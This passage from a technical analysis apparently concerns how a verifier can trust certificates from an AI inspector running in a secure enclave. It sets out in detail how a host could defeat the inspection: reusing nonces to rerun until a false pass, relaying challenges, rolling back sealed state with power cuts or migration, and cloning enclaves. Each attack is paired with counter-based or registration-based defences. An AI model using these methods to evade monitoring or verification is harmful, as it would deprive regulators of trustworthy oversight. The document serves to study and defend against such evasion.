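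The verifier can't conclude that this was the only inspection, because nothing in the exchange shows that the host could use n in only one run. The host carries the nonce to the enclave and can keep a copy. A newly started inspector has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't recognise a nonce that another run has already used. The hardware signs whatever data the enclave supplies. The nonce is "used once" only in the sense that the verifier issues it once and accepts one answer. This limits the number of certificates the verifier accepts, but a host that wants a false pass needs only one to be accepted.

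Engineers rely on being able to copy nonces. In the devices that Tschofenig and colleagues describe, a lead component may pass a nonce to several others, and each returns its own genuine evidence. An AI inspector that runs on a processor and a graphics chip could reasonably share one nonce between them in the same way.

The host in the running example can therefore rerun the inspector as before, supplying n each time, and any run that passes yields a certificate with the right nonce. Forcing a shutdown during an inspection may erase a failing result. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* treats a forced shutdown only as denial of service, because the working data are lost with the machine and no secret leaks, which is fair where secrecy is the concern.

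Retries are harmless when a cheating provider is unlikely to succeed even after many tries, as in Song's system. Its security bound covers a provider that abandons and retries proofs up to 2^64 times. In the default setting, a provider that fakes half of the computation has to pass 105 random checks, each with an even chance of catching it. One try succeeds with probability 2^−105, so the chance of success over 2^64 tries is about 2^−41. Retries are not harmless with an AI inspector that passes one violator in 20, because each try could have a 5% chance of success.

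Song explicitly does not try to stop a provider from redrawing its own nonce until it likes the response. This is reasonable for a system meant to catch providers who cut costs, because each redraw requires a full computation. But a developer that stands to lose its most capable product would willingly pay for twenty redraws.

The verifier could make n harder to reuse by encrypting it to the key of one running enclave. A restarted inspector would have a new key and need a new nonce, so the verifier would learn of the restart. The verifier would still have to decide whether to believe that the first run crashed. This also assumes that the host cannot copy the running enclave together with its key.

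### How many runs fit before the deadline

A deadline limits the number of runs. If the nonce is valid for a time D, one inspection takes a time T, and the host has M suitable machines that each run one inspection at a time, then

runs = M × ⌊D / T⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 24-hour deadline and a 20-minute inspection allow 72 runs on each machine. With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, a violator then has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one pass. A compliant developer that runs the inspector once has only a 95 per cent chance. To hold the violator to 5 per cent over 72 independent runs, the inspector would need a false-pass rate of about 0.07 per cent, or 1 in 1,400.

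The next table gives the violator's chances under shorter deadlines, again for a 20-minute inspection with a 5 per cent false-pass rate.

| Deadline | Runs on one machine | Chance of a false pass | Runs on ten machines | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72 | 98% | 720 | over 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 18 | 60% | 180 | over 99.9% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 26% | 60 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 14% | 30 | 79% |
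| 30 minutes | 1 | 5% | 10 | 40% |

A tight deadline limits reruns by a host with one machine, but a large AI developer has thousands of machines. Even for one machine, the formula can underestimate the number of attempts. If the host can tell after five minutes that a run is going badly and stops it, it can make up to 288 attempts in a day. The host may also own faster hardware than the verifier assumed when it set the deadline.

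Short deadlines are easy to meet when a device only has to sign something. In an example in the IETF draft, the nonce is valid for ten minutes, which is half the time a 20-minute inspection needs. Honest hosts also need time to rerun inspections that fail. Suppose 2 per cent of runs end in a crash or a lost connection. With a 30-minute deadline, an honest host has time for only one run, so it misses one deadline in 50. With an hour, it has time for three runs and misses about one deadline in 125,000. But the violator can also try three times, which raises its chance of a false pass from 5 to 14 per cent.

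Codebases also take different amounts of time to inspect. For audits like Rowstron's, a common deadline long enough for the slowest inspection would allow four runs of the quickest. The verifier could set a separate deadline for each codebase, but it would have to predict how long it takes to inspect code it isn't allowed to see.

### Passing the challenge to another machine

The host can use ten machines on one challenge because the nonce is not tied to any of them. It can forward n to any genuine enclave that will answer, which engineers call relaying. In the running example, relaying doesn't make the verdict false, since the certificate is about the codebase with hash x, and x is the same on every machine. But it matters if the agreement specifies where the inspector runs, for instance on monitored hardware or in a neutral country, as Harack and colleagues propose.

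*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the simplest form of the attack. The attacker starts an enclave on a machine they can physically tamper with and obtains a genuine report. They then present the report with certificates that a trusted organisation has published for its own machines. Unless something links the report to those certificates, the verifier accepts the report as coming from the organisation's guarded premises.

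*Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats relaying as the main threat to a verifier who wants to know which data centre a virtual machine is in. The verifier compares evidence from the protected virtual machine with evidence from a separate security chip on the server. A host can run the virtual machine on its own premises and forward every request for the security chip to a server in a real cloud data centre. Both answers still contain the verifier's nonce. The host must also make the software measurements from the two machines agree, so a careless relay fails.

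A relay can also expose the verifier's secrets. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) analyses cases in which a client sends confidential data to a receiver that the attacker can read, while a genuine protected service behind that receiver does the expected work. In an inspection, the host could forward the challenge to a real inspector, return the inspector's report, and give the verifier the host's own key for encrypting the secret test questions. Putting pk into the data field prevents this substitution, but the host could still read the questions if it copied the inspector's private key out of the enclave.

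*PRA-TLS* (2026) ties an answer to a machine by using a key that enclaves can derive only on the same machine and under the same conditions. One enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and a second enclave, which received the challenge, tries to decrypt it. If the host has relayed the request to another machine, the two keys differ and the decryption fails. A verifier that registered one machine for each job and tied answers to it in this way would reduce M to 1. With a 24-hour deadline, the host could still make 72 runs, or more if several copies of the inspector fit on the machine at once.

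## Rollback of saved state and the use of monotonic counters

An inspector that kept a record of its earlier runs could refuse to start the second of those 72. But the record would have to survive restarts, so it would have to be stored on the host's disk in a sealed file. The host cannot read or edit that file, but it can replace it with an older copy.

For example, a program in an enclave might guard a secret with a four-digit PIN, allow three guesses and seal the number of wrong guesses to disk. Before guessing, the host copies the sealed file, which records zero wrong guesses. It then makes three wrong guesses, stops the enclave, restores the copy and restarts the enclave with three new guesses. The host needs at most 3,333 restarts to find the PIN among the 10,000 possibilities, which takes less than two and a half days at a minute per restart.

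An inspector may need similar limits. Suppose a developer whose code fails may ask the inspector only three questions about why, because the answers that help an honest developer fix the code also help a violator disguise a bypass. The inspector might also examine code more thoroughly if the same developer has failed before. A developer who can restore an older copy of the inspector's saved state can erase the record of past failures and ask as many questions as they like.

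### State continuity

A program has state continuity if, after any interruption, it resumes from the state it was in when the interruption came. Raoul Strackx and Frank Piessens, in *Ariadne* (2016), break this into three requirements:

- Nobody can pass off an old state as the latest one.
- Once the program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances again.
- A sudden loss of power never leaves the program permanently unable to resume.

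The rule about inputs blocks a variant of the PIN attack in which the host enters a guess, learns whether it was right, and cuts the power before the program has recorded it. The file on disk is still the newest one that exists, but it does not count the guess. The rule about power loss protects honest hosts. It also makes the problem hard, because a program that could never restart would satisfy the other two rules.

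### Stale memory and stale files

Current hardware prevents rollback well while the inspector is running. On SEV-SNP, according to Asad and colleagues, a virtual machine that reads its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an exception. The processor keeps a table that records the virtual machine that owns each physical page and the page's address in that machine. When the virtual machine accepts a page, it sets a mark in this table. If the host later maps another page to the same address, the new page lacks the mark and the next access raises an exception. The virtual machine should then shut down, because if it accepted the new page, the host could switch between the two at will.

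The host can pause such a machine for a week, and the machine will continue where it stopped. The host can also take a snapshot of the encrypted memory, but it can't load the snapshot into a newly started machine, because the processor gives every virtual machine its own encryption key, even when two start from identical images. Migration needs more care because the receiving server has to be able to use the state. On SEV-SNP, migration commands go through a security processor on the chip, which the host's software does not control. An inspector rarely needs to move in the middle of a job, so the verifier can require a configuration that forbids migration, where the hardware offers one.

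These protections cover memory but not the disk. While the inspector runs, it can guard its own file by keeping a hash of the latest version in memory and checking the file against it at every read. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) explains that this fails after a restart because the hash is lost with the rest of the memory. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) likewise notes that someone can revert the stored state undetected when the power goes off.

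The host decides when the program has to reload its saved state. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018), citing Intel's developer guide, notes that an SGX enclave loses its memory whenever the surrounding application closes it or crashes, and whenever the machine hibernates or shuts down. After any of these events, the program starts with empty memory and a correctly sealed file. It cannot distinguish an accidental power failure from a host cutting the power and substituting an older sealed file.

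### How a counter exposes an old file

In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's discussion board, Sam5 asked whether an enclave can defend itself against a host that restores an earlier checkpoint. A reply from an Intel account conceded that the processor does not directly provide this protection, but suggested using the monotonic counter and trusted clock in the management engine, a separate controller on the same machine. The counter works because the host cannot return it to an earlier value when restoring an old file.

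To save its state s, the inspector does the following:

1. c ← increment(counter)
2. f ← seal(s, c)
3. write f to disk
4. release the answer

After a restart, it does this:

5. read f from disk
6. (s, v) ← unseal(f)
7. c ← read(counter)
8. if v = c, continue from s; otherwise stop

Line 1 raises the counter and returns the new value, so no two saves get the same number. Line 2 encrypts the state and the number together, which prevents the host from putting a new number on an old state. Line 3 hands the file to the host. The answer comes last because otherwise the host could receive it, cut the power before the count changed, and keep an answer that was never counted.

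Line 6 fails if the host has altered the file. Line 7 is vulnerable to replay when the counter sits outside the processor, because the host carries the messages between the counter and the inspector and could resend an old reading. The inspector therefore has to send a nonce with its request, and the counter has to include that nonce in an authenticated reply. Line 8 compares the numbers.

Suppose the counter is at 7 and file 7 records that the developer has asked no questions. The developer asks one, which raises the counter to 8 and produces file 8. If the developer now restarts the inspector with file 7, the file's number doesn't match the counter, so the inspector stops.

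### When the power fails between two steps

If the power fails after line 1 but before line 3 has finished, the counter is at 8 but the newest file on disk is file 7. An honest host can then only supply file 7, and the inspector refuses it exactly as it would in an attack. Brandenburger and colleagues raise this objection to counters in general, because the program cannot distinguish a crash from a rollback.

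The inspector could instead write file 8 first and then raise the counter from 7 to 8. If the power fails between the two steps, the counter is still at 7. The inspector must then accept a file that is one ahead of the counter and make the missing increment. It must also accept file 7, because the power might have failed before file 8 reached the disk.

A dishonest host can exploit this leniency. It submits a codebase with a bypass, lets the inspector seal its verdict in file 8, and cuts the power before the counter increments. It then restarts the inspector from file 7 and repeats the inspection until it has twenty different files, all numbered 8. The host cannot read the verdicts until the inspector releases them. Once the host allows the increment, the counter stands at 8 and all twenty files match it. The host loads them in turn, and the inspector releases the verdict in each, because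 otherwise honest hosts would lose verdicts in crashes. If each run independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the host has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

| Order | State after a power failure in between | What the inspector does at the next start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment, then store | Counter at 8, newest file numbered 7 | Refuses file 7 | An honest host is locked out |
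| Store, then increment | Counter at 7, newest file numbered 8 | Accepts file 7 or file 8 | A dishonest host can make many files numbered 8 |

More elaborate schemes save the input before processing it and, after a crash, process the same input again. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that these schemes work only if the program is deterministic, so that rerunning it gives the same answer. An AI inspector would have to save its random seed along with the input, and its arithmetic would have to be exactly repeatable. Otherwise, each crash would give the host another chance to get a different answer.

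For an inspector, the simpler choice is to increment first and accept the lockouts, because they should be rare. Suppose 2 per cent of runs crash at a random moment, a run takes 20 minutes, and the inspector saves once per run, with one second between the start of the increment and the end of the write. A crash would then fall within that second about once in 60,000 runs. A machine that inspected code around the clock would be locked out about once every two years or slightly longer.

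In an inspection, the verifier must be the one to authorise a fresh start after a lockout. The host can cause a lockout on purpose by cutting the power at the right moment, and it will do so if the verifier routinely responds by clearing the record. Restoring an old state can be legitimate, as when an administrator recovers from a failed disk. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) addresses legitimate rollback and aims to make it secure and leave an audit trail. Under an inspection agreement, the verifier could approve each reset individually and ask for an explanation if a machine needed two in a year.

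### How fast counters are, and how long they last

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured the counters that Intel supplied with SGX. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the processor model, and a read took 60 to 140. The memory behind the counter wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days, or in two years if it saved once a minute.

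These figures rule the counters out for a busy payment server, but an inspector needs far fewer increments. One increment per 20-minute run adds at most a quarter of a second, and at that rate 1.05 million writes would last about 40 years.

The experiments also exposed weaknesses that matter more here, because the host owns the machine. Intel kept the counters outside the processor, in the flash memory chip that holds the machine's start-up software. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted every counter. Deletion alone does not let the host return to an old file. SGX gives each new counter a fresh identifier and, as Alder and colleagues explain, nobody can recreate a deleted counter on the same machine under its old identifier with a lower value. An inspector that finds a file but no matching counter should stop. If it can instead create a new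 counter and carry on, the host can remove the battery to delete the old counter and then supply an old file.

Where protected memory wears out quickly, it helps to change as few bits as possible. Strackx and Piessens showed that changing one bit per saved state is enough. At least one bit must change, because otherwise the old file and the new one would match the protected memory equally well. An ordinary binary counter changes four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). A Gray code, which writes numbers so that neighbours always differ in one bit, changes only one, from 0100 to 1100. The reduction hardly matters for an inspector that saves a few dozen times a day, but it could matter in a cheap device that saves constantly.

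The main obstacle is finding a suitable counter. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting the stored data of cloud applications, reports that Intel offered counters only on some processors. It judges them too slow and short-lived to be practical, as it does the counters in Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips found in many computers. Its own model for a counter is a small USB computer with a replay-protected memory block, a feature of the flash storage used in phones and other small devices. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep their keys, can also provide counters. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* cites the counter objects in one made by Thales.

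*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial enclaves still rarely offer monotonic counters. It presents Keyfort, a system that adds counters to the trusted firmware of processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Keyfort ties each counter to a program's identity rather than to one version of its code, so the count survives a software update. It also limits how many copies of the program may run at once on the device and includes that limit in the attestation report. The measures for state continuity take about 160 lines of code and slow programs down by less than 1.5 per cent. Keyfort is meant for RISC-V processors in cars and small connected devices, so it doesn't help a verifier whose host runs its models on AMD or Intel servers.

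That verifier could bring its own counter, for instance in a security module that it installs and seals in the host's data centre. Since an inspector rarely uses the counter, even a slow module would be fast enough. The host could unplug the module, which would stop the inspections but would not hide any of them.

Matetic and colleagues argued from their measurements that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so ROTE keeps each enclave's counter on a group of machines.

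### What happens to the counter when the enclave moves

A counter belongs to one machine, but cloud companies regularly move virtual machines between servers. By 2018, researchers had worked out how to move an SGX enclave's working memory. Alder and colleagues showed that doing so without also moving the counters opened a way back to old files. With an inspector, the attack would run as follows:

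1. On server A, the inspector creates a counter, raises it to 1 and saves file 1, which records no questions.
2. The developer asks its three questions, and the inspector saves files 2, 3 and 4.
3. The host moves the inspector to server B, where it has no counter yet.
4. The host announces a shutdown. The inspector creates a counter on server B, raises it to 1 and saves its state.
5. The host restarts the inspector on server B but supplies file 1 from server A. The numbers match, and the developer has three questions again.

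SGX's own sealing keys differ between machines, so file 1 would normally be unreadable on server B. The attack therefore needs an enclave that encrypts its files under a key that moves with it, such as one from a cloud provider's key service. Programmers have good reason to use such a key, because the enclave would otherwise lose its data when it moved. Alder and colleagues described the attacks on two published systems, one for payments and one for replicated services, which would be safe on a single machine but not under this kind of migration.

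Their remedy is to move the count along with the enclave. Before it sends anything, the source enclave deletes its counters and waits for confirmation, so nobody can resume the old copy. The destination then starts a new counter at zero and adds the old value as an offset:

effective count = offset + new counter

A counter that had reached 4 on server A thus continues from 4 on server B. Raising the new counter step by step would give the same result, but each increment is slow, so higher counts would take longer.

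This remedy relies on trusting the operator, who is the suspect in an inspection. A helper enclave on each server checks that the other server belongs to the same data centre, using credentials that the operator installs in advance. That is sensible when the operator wants to keep outsiders' machines away. In an inspection, the verifier would have to install the credentials instead and decide which machines may receive the inspector.

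### Programs that misuse their own state

A working counter does not help if the program checks it at the wrong moment. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) broadens the definition of state continuity to cover everything a program relies on, including its variables in memory. Under this definition, the program must always act on the state it expects, even if the host pauses it at any instruction or runs several of its threads at once. The paper analyses three open-source SGX applications with the Tamarin prover, a tool that tries either to find a sequence of steps that violates a stated property or to prove that none exists.

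Hyperledger Sawtooth is a blockchain system that picks the author of the next block by lottery. In the original design, each participant's enclave drew a random waiting time, incremented a counter and recorded its value. After the wait, the enclave checked that the counter still had that value, issued a certificate and incremented the counter again. Analysis with the Tamarin prover showed that a participant could run two processes that shared the counter, let both read it before either incremented it, and get two certificates where the rules allow one. The developers moved the second increment to the start of the step, before the check. A Tamarin proof then showed that each participant gets only one certificate per draw.

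SGXEnabledAccess lets patients share data from medical sensors and withdraw their permission later. The patient's device sends numbered messages that keep the permission alive, and the enclave accepts a message only if its number is higher than the last. An attacker could give the same message to two threads and pause both threads just after the comparison, so that both accepted it. The stale message could then extend access to the patient's data. The researchers fixed this with a lock that lets only one thread at a time compare and update the number.

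In BI-SGX, a platform for analysing confidential data, the enclave seals each record but leaves the list matching numbers to records in an ordinary database. The host can therefore answer a request for record 5 with record 3, whose seal is valid. Sealing each record's number with the record would let the enclave detect the substitution.

Jangid and colleagues had found such problems in many applications and chose these three to illustrate state kept in counters, in variables and in sealed files, so the cases are weak evidence of how common the flaws are. The researchers also wrote the models by hand, so their proofs apply to the programs only as far as the models are faithful. Still, an inspector could easily repeat the mistakes. If it reads how many questions the developer has asked, answers, and only then raises the count, it may count two questions sent at the same instant as one. It should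 raise the count first and use the value that the increment returns.

### Numbering the runs

With a reliable counter, the inspector can number its runs. When it first starts, it creates a counter and draws a random identifier a, which it keeps in its sealed file. At the beginning of every run, before it opens the codebase, it raises the counter and takes the new value as the run number r. Both go into the certificate:

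data field = H(j, n, x, v, pk, a, r)

The inspector has to increment the monotonic counter at the start of each run. If it did so only when it reached a verdict, the host could interrupt a run that was going badly, and the counter would not show that the run had begun. Because the counter numbers the runs, a verifier that last saw run 7 and now receives a pass from run 12 knows that the inspector began four runs for which the verifier has no certificate.

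A missing number proves that a run began, and nothing more. The run may have ended in a fail that the host deleted, but it may also have crashed. How much the verifier should read into it depends on how often each happens. Take the inspector from the earlier examples, which passes 95 per cent of compliant codebases and 5 per cent of violators, and suppose that 2 per cent of runs crash. A violator hides every fail, so about 95 per cent of its runs go missing. If compliant hosts report their fails, only their crashes go missing, which is 2 per cent of runs. If they hide fails too, 6.9 per cent go missing. For a pass that follows g missing runs on the same codebase, the likelihood ratio is

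19 × (share missing for compliant hosts / share missing for violators)^g

| Missing runs before the pass | Ratio if compliant hosts report their fails | Ratio if compliant hosts hide them too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.10 |

One missing run is enough to make a pass nearly worthless, or even slight evidence against the host. This is hard on an honest developer whose machine crashed, but the developer can run the inspection again. A pass without a gap raises the ratio from 0.40 to 7.6, and another raises it to about 144. A violator that reruns the inspection will probably add more gaps. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the crash rate is known, but the host has an incentive to exaggerate how often its machines crash.

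The host may also explain a gap by claiming that the missing runs were on other code or for another regulator. A separate counter for each verifier rules out the claim about another regulator; SGX allowed up to 256 counters per enclave. To check the claim about other code, the inspector can use its sealed file, which the counter now protects from rollback. It writes the hash of the codebase to the file at the start of each run and the verdict at the end. The certificate for run 12 can then record that runs 8 to 11 examined the same codebase, that three failed and that one never finished. The host can no longer hide a fail by deleting its certificate. Only the unfinished run remains ambiguous, since the host may have cut it off to avoid a fail.

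### The second machine

Brandenburger and colleagues consider the main disadvantage of counters to be that each is bound to one server. In an inspection, this also creates a loophole. A host with ten machines can start an inspector on each, and each inspector creates its own counter, which begins at 1. If the ten runs are independent, a violator has a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. It can then present the certificate from a passing run, which correctly gives the run number as 1, and the verifier sees no gap in the numbering.

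The host can also do this without a second machine, by starting the inspector on the first one with no sealed file. The inspector cannot distinguish this from its first start, so it creates a new counter with a new identifier and begins again at 1. The check in line 8 protects against an old file, but it does not help when the file is missing.

Both tricks fail if the verifier registers the identifier *a* before the first inspection and accepts no other. A certificate from another machine, or from a restart without the file, carries the wrong identifier. This requires the inspector to keep the identifier where only that installation can use it, under a sealing key that never leaves the machine. Otherwise the host could take the file to a second machine, as in the migration attack. The host could also run copies of the inspector that share the registered counter. Whether the numbering still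 works then depends on how the program uses the counter, as the Sawtooth case shows.

Even with registration, the developer can rehearse by trying versions of its code on unregistered inspectors before submitting one to the registered inspector.

When the registered machine fails, the host needs a new identifier, and its record restarts unless the verifier carries over the old count. A host can therefore break its machine deliberately to escape a bad record. To guard against this, the verifier should keep its own copy of the last run number and the tally of verdicts it has seen, and ask to examine the broken machine. It still will not learn of runs that took place after the last certificate it received.

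### The inspector that keeps nothing

One could avoid all this by giving the inspector no saved state. It would receive the codebase and a nonce, return a verdict, and lose everything when it stops. The host would have no file to roll back, there would be no counter to wear out, and a crash could not lock anyone out. Brandenburger and colleagues say that losing memory at a restart does not matter for stateless programs, but that such programs are generally not very useful.

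Wiping the inspector's memory also protects the host's secrets, which Baker and colleagues see as the advantage of AI auditors. But an inspector without memory cannot enforce a limit of three questions, treat a developer more strictly after earlier failures, or number the certificates it issues.

The conflict is limited because the count can be stored separately from the secrets, which are in the code the model reads and the notes it makes while working. The agreed program can consist of the AI model and a small conventional wrapper, and only the wrapper needs to write to the sealed file. After each run, the wrapper erases the model's working memory and keeps a short, fixed-format record of the run number, the hash of the codebase and the verdict.

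The fixed format matters because a model that could write free text into the file could copy a piece of the host's code there, by mistake or because someone had manipulated it, and a later run could disclose that code. A record that adds only a pass, a fail or "unfinished" for each run carries less than two bits about that run's outcome, and the hash reveals nothing to anyone who does not already have the code or a good guess at it. The verifier does learn how often the host has run the inspector, which a developer might consider commercially sensitive, but the verifier needs this information.

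Although the model is stateless in this arrangement, the inspector still keeps state in the wrapper's small file, and protecting that file with a counter raises the same problems as before. If the host has no usable counter, the verifier must keep the count outside the host's machine, where restarting the inspector cannot change it.

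## Cloning: many copies that look like one inspector

A host can get twenty verdicts without restarting anything. It can leave the first inspector running, start nineteen more copies beside it, and give every copy the newest saved file. A counter that only detects old files will not flag any of them.

### One old state, or two enclaves

In the notation of *The Forking Way*, where input i moves an enclave from state s to f(s, i), an honest host and the two attacks compare as follows:

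- Honest host: s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), then s₂ = f(s₁, i₂)
- Rollback: s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), restart from s₀, then s₂′ = f(s₀, i₂)
- Cloning: enclave E computes s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), and enclave E′ computes s₁′ = f(s₀, i₂)

Both attacks leave the host with the same pair of states, but only rollback uses an out-of-date file, which a counter can reveal.

According to *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023), the two histories diverge only if the host starts the second copy, E′, before the first, E, saves its new state. If E′ starts later, rollback protection forces it to load that state. An inspector that saves only at the end of a 20-minute run gives the host 20 minutes to start the second copy, while one that saves as soon as it starts leaves a second or two.

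### Copying a running enclave, or starting it twice

Cloning could mean duplicating an enclave while it runs, along with its keys, notes and half-finished reasoning. A host that could do this might pause an inspection halfway and continue it twenty times from that point. Current hardware makes this very hard. SGX assigns each page of protected memory to one enclave and prevents other enclaves from using a copy, and SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine under its own key.

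Some developers want to bring back the ability to copy enclaves, because ordinary Linux programs often duplicate themselves with the fork operation. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system that supports fork for enclaves. Its driver copies an enclave only if the enclave is in a special clone state. A verifier that accepted such a platform would have to make sure that the inspector could never enter that state.

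The easier way to clone an inspector is to start the same program twice with the same disk. On SGX, only the machine's resources limit how many enclaves a host can start from one program. SGX identifies an enclave by its developer and a hash of its code, and all the copies share both. Briongos and colleagues note that Intel acknowledges it offers no way to tell the copies apart.

Copies on the same machine also share a sealing key, so any copy can open a file that another has sealed, even if the file holds a secret that the verifier gave to only one inspector. The same applies to signing keys, so a signing key that an inspector keeps on disk identifies the program and the machine but not the individual copy.

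A copy on a second machine can't read those files, but an inspector that keeps no memory between runs doesn't need them.

### The study of 72 applications

To find out how often cloning matters, Briongos and colleagues took SGX projects from two public lists. They excluded libraries, frameworks, attacks and anything without documentation. Of the 148 projects in the relevant categories, 55 had no proper design description. For each of the 72 projects left after all exclusions, they examined whether the program saves state and whether an attacker could exploit that state by rolling it back or by running copies. They did not count attacks that only crash the program.

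They judged 14 of the 72 vulnerable to cloning, and sorted the attacks into three classes.

| Class | Vulnerable applications | What the host does with the copies | Whether rollback also works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases held in memory | 5 | Connects clients to different copies, so they don't see each other's updates | No, because there is no saved state to roll back |
| Programs that save their state | 7 | Starts two copies from one saved state, updates one and answers from the other | Yes for 4; the other 3 use a monotonic counter |
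| Privacy proxies | 2 | Gives each user a separate copy, so no other user's requests hide theirs | No, because there is no saved state to roll back |

Half of the vulnerable applications thus have nothing to roll back. In the second class, a client might store a new value through one copy of the enclave and then be connected to the other. The client assumes the enclave has crashed and restarted, checks the attestation report, and finds it valid. It then reads the old value, so the host has achieved the effect of a rollback without presenting an old file.

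A study of design documents can show that a program has no way to detect a second copy. That is good evidence of a weakness, since SGX doesn't provide one either. But such a study can't show that an attack would work on the finished software, and 42 of the 72 projects had no complete open-source code to check. A favourable rating may also be wrong, if the software lacks a protection included in its description. The figure of 14 out of 72 is not an estimate of the share of all SGX programs at risk, because lists made up largely of research projects are not a random sample.

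The test also checks for harm to an enclave's state, and none of the seven machine-learning applications failed it. This is little evidence that cloning an AI inspector is harmless, since the host may gain simply because each copy makes different random choices.

Briongos and Soriente did carry out one attack in full, against BI-SGX, the data-analysis platform in which a host could answer a request for one record with another. They first implemented the fix that Jangid and colleagues had proposed, in which the enclave takes each record's number from a counter and seals it with the record. Then they defeated the fix with two copies. If the counter stands at 7, the attack goes as follows:

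1. The host gives one record to copy E and a different record to copy E′.
2. E raises the counter to 8, and the host pauses it.
3. E′ raises the counter to 9.
4. Both copies read the counter and get 9.
5. Each seals its record under number 9, so the host can answer a request for record 9 with either.

The researchers timed the two copies by hand, but note that an attacker could use an existing tool that closely controls an enclave's execution. BI-SGX's developers agreed to consider cloning in later releases.

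### Twenty verdicts without a restart

Suppose an inspector has sound protection against rollback. It loads file 7, confirms that the counter is at 7, and examines the codebase. It then raises the counter, seals its new state and releases the verdict. A host can start twenty copies from file 7, and all of them pass the check if they make it before any of them raises the counter. Each copy then raises the counter by one as it finishes, taking it from 7 to 27, and releases its own verdict. The host gets twenty verdicts although no copy has restarted or read an old file.

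To close this gap, the inspector should also check, after raising the counter, that the returned value is exactly one more than the number in the file it loaded. If that number is 7, the first copy to finish gets 8 and continues, and the others get 9 or more and stop. The host can't pick a favourable copy to finish first, because it doesn't see any verdict before the counter goes up. Numbering runs at the start also works if each copy uses the value returned by its own increment. BI-SGX failed because its copies raised the counter and read it in separate steps.

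These precautions require every copy to use the same counter. An inspector without saved state has no counter, and *The Forking Way* warns that enclaves without saved state remain vulnerable to cloning if their output is partly random.

One of its examples is a blockchain scheme called Proof-of-Useful-Work. A participant's enclave completes a useful task and draws a random number, and a good enough draw lets the participant propose the next block. The signed result includes a hash of the current block, which rules out old results much as a nonce would. But a participant can give the same task and the same block to two enclaves and get two draws.

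FastKitten, which runs contracts among a fixed group of clients, has a stronger defence against rollback. In every round, the clients sign the state they last saw, and the enclave stops if its own state differs. But if the contract runs a lottery, the host can still start a second enclave from the current state, pass the clients' signed messages to both, and forward whichever draw it prefers. The host can do the same with the verdicts of an inspector protected by a nonce and a counter check at start-up.

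*The Forking Way* examined 29 blockchain platforms that use enclaves and found five vulnerable to forking. Four were vulnerable to cloning alone, and one to both cloning and rollback. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a later design for confidential blockchains, acknowledges that a host can choose among the results of identical enclaves and leaves a fix to future work.

Copies on one machine weaken a short deadline just as extra machines do. But the copies compete for memory and processors, so a host whose server can barely hold one large AI inspector gains nothing from copying it. The risk is greater when a small inspector runs on a large server.

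### How well the defences work

A defence may not cover copies on other machines, or it may catch only copies that run at the same time and miss a host that runs them one after another.

| Defence | Copies on the same machine | Copies on other machines | Runs one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only one registered chip | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Reserving or rechecking counters | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
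| Watching the processor's cache | Mostly covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Short leases from an outside service | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A fresh key that the verifier admits once | Covered | Covered | Covered until the verifier admits a replacement |

An attestation report from SEV-SNP normally contains a value unique to the chip, so the verifier can register one chip and reject certificates from any other. However, two copies on that chip show the same value. According to Asad and colleagues, cloud providers can also have reports signed with a key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. The verifier should reject reports signed this way. The report also has a REPORT_ID field, which they list only as an identifier for the report. Before relying on this field, a verifier would have to establish that its value stays the same throughout a virtual machine's life and differs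 between virtual machines.

Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, reject tying applications to particular machines because cloud services need to move and grow. An inspection usually doesn't need to move or grow.

In 2016, SGX could hide a chip's identity and still reveal when two proofs came from the same chip. *Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a mode in which the signature carries a pseudonym computed from the chip's key and a chosen value. If every participant uses the same value, two proofs from one chip carry the same pseudonym. This works when everyone publishes their proofs, as on a blockchain. But if a host makes twenty certificates and submits only one, the verifier has no others to compare it with.

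Firmware could also block an enclave from starting while another with the same measurement is active, as Keyfort by Wilde and colleagues does, but it can only detect enclaves on its own device.

**Reserving every counter.** *Proof of Luck* is a blockchain design in which each participant's enclave draws a random number and the luckiest draw wins. Running more copies would give a participant more draws, so the enclave must check that no other copy is running. When it starts, it can try to create all 256 counters that SGX allowed it. If it succeeds, a second copy will be unable to create any and will stop. Briongos and colleagues object that this leaves no counters for other applications on the machine, but Milutinovic and colleagues say the limit applied separately to each enclave identity.

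The published algorithm uses a method with less overhead. The enclave increments a single counter when it starts and reads it again just before it signs. If another copy has started in between, the value has changed and the enclave stops. When several copies overlap, only the last to start can finish.

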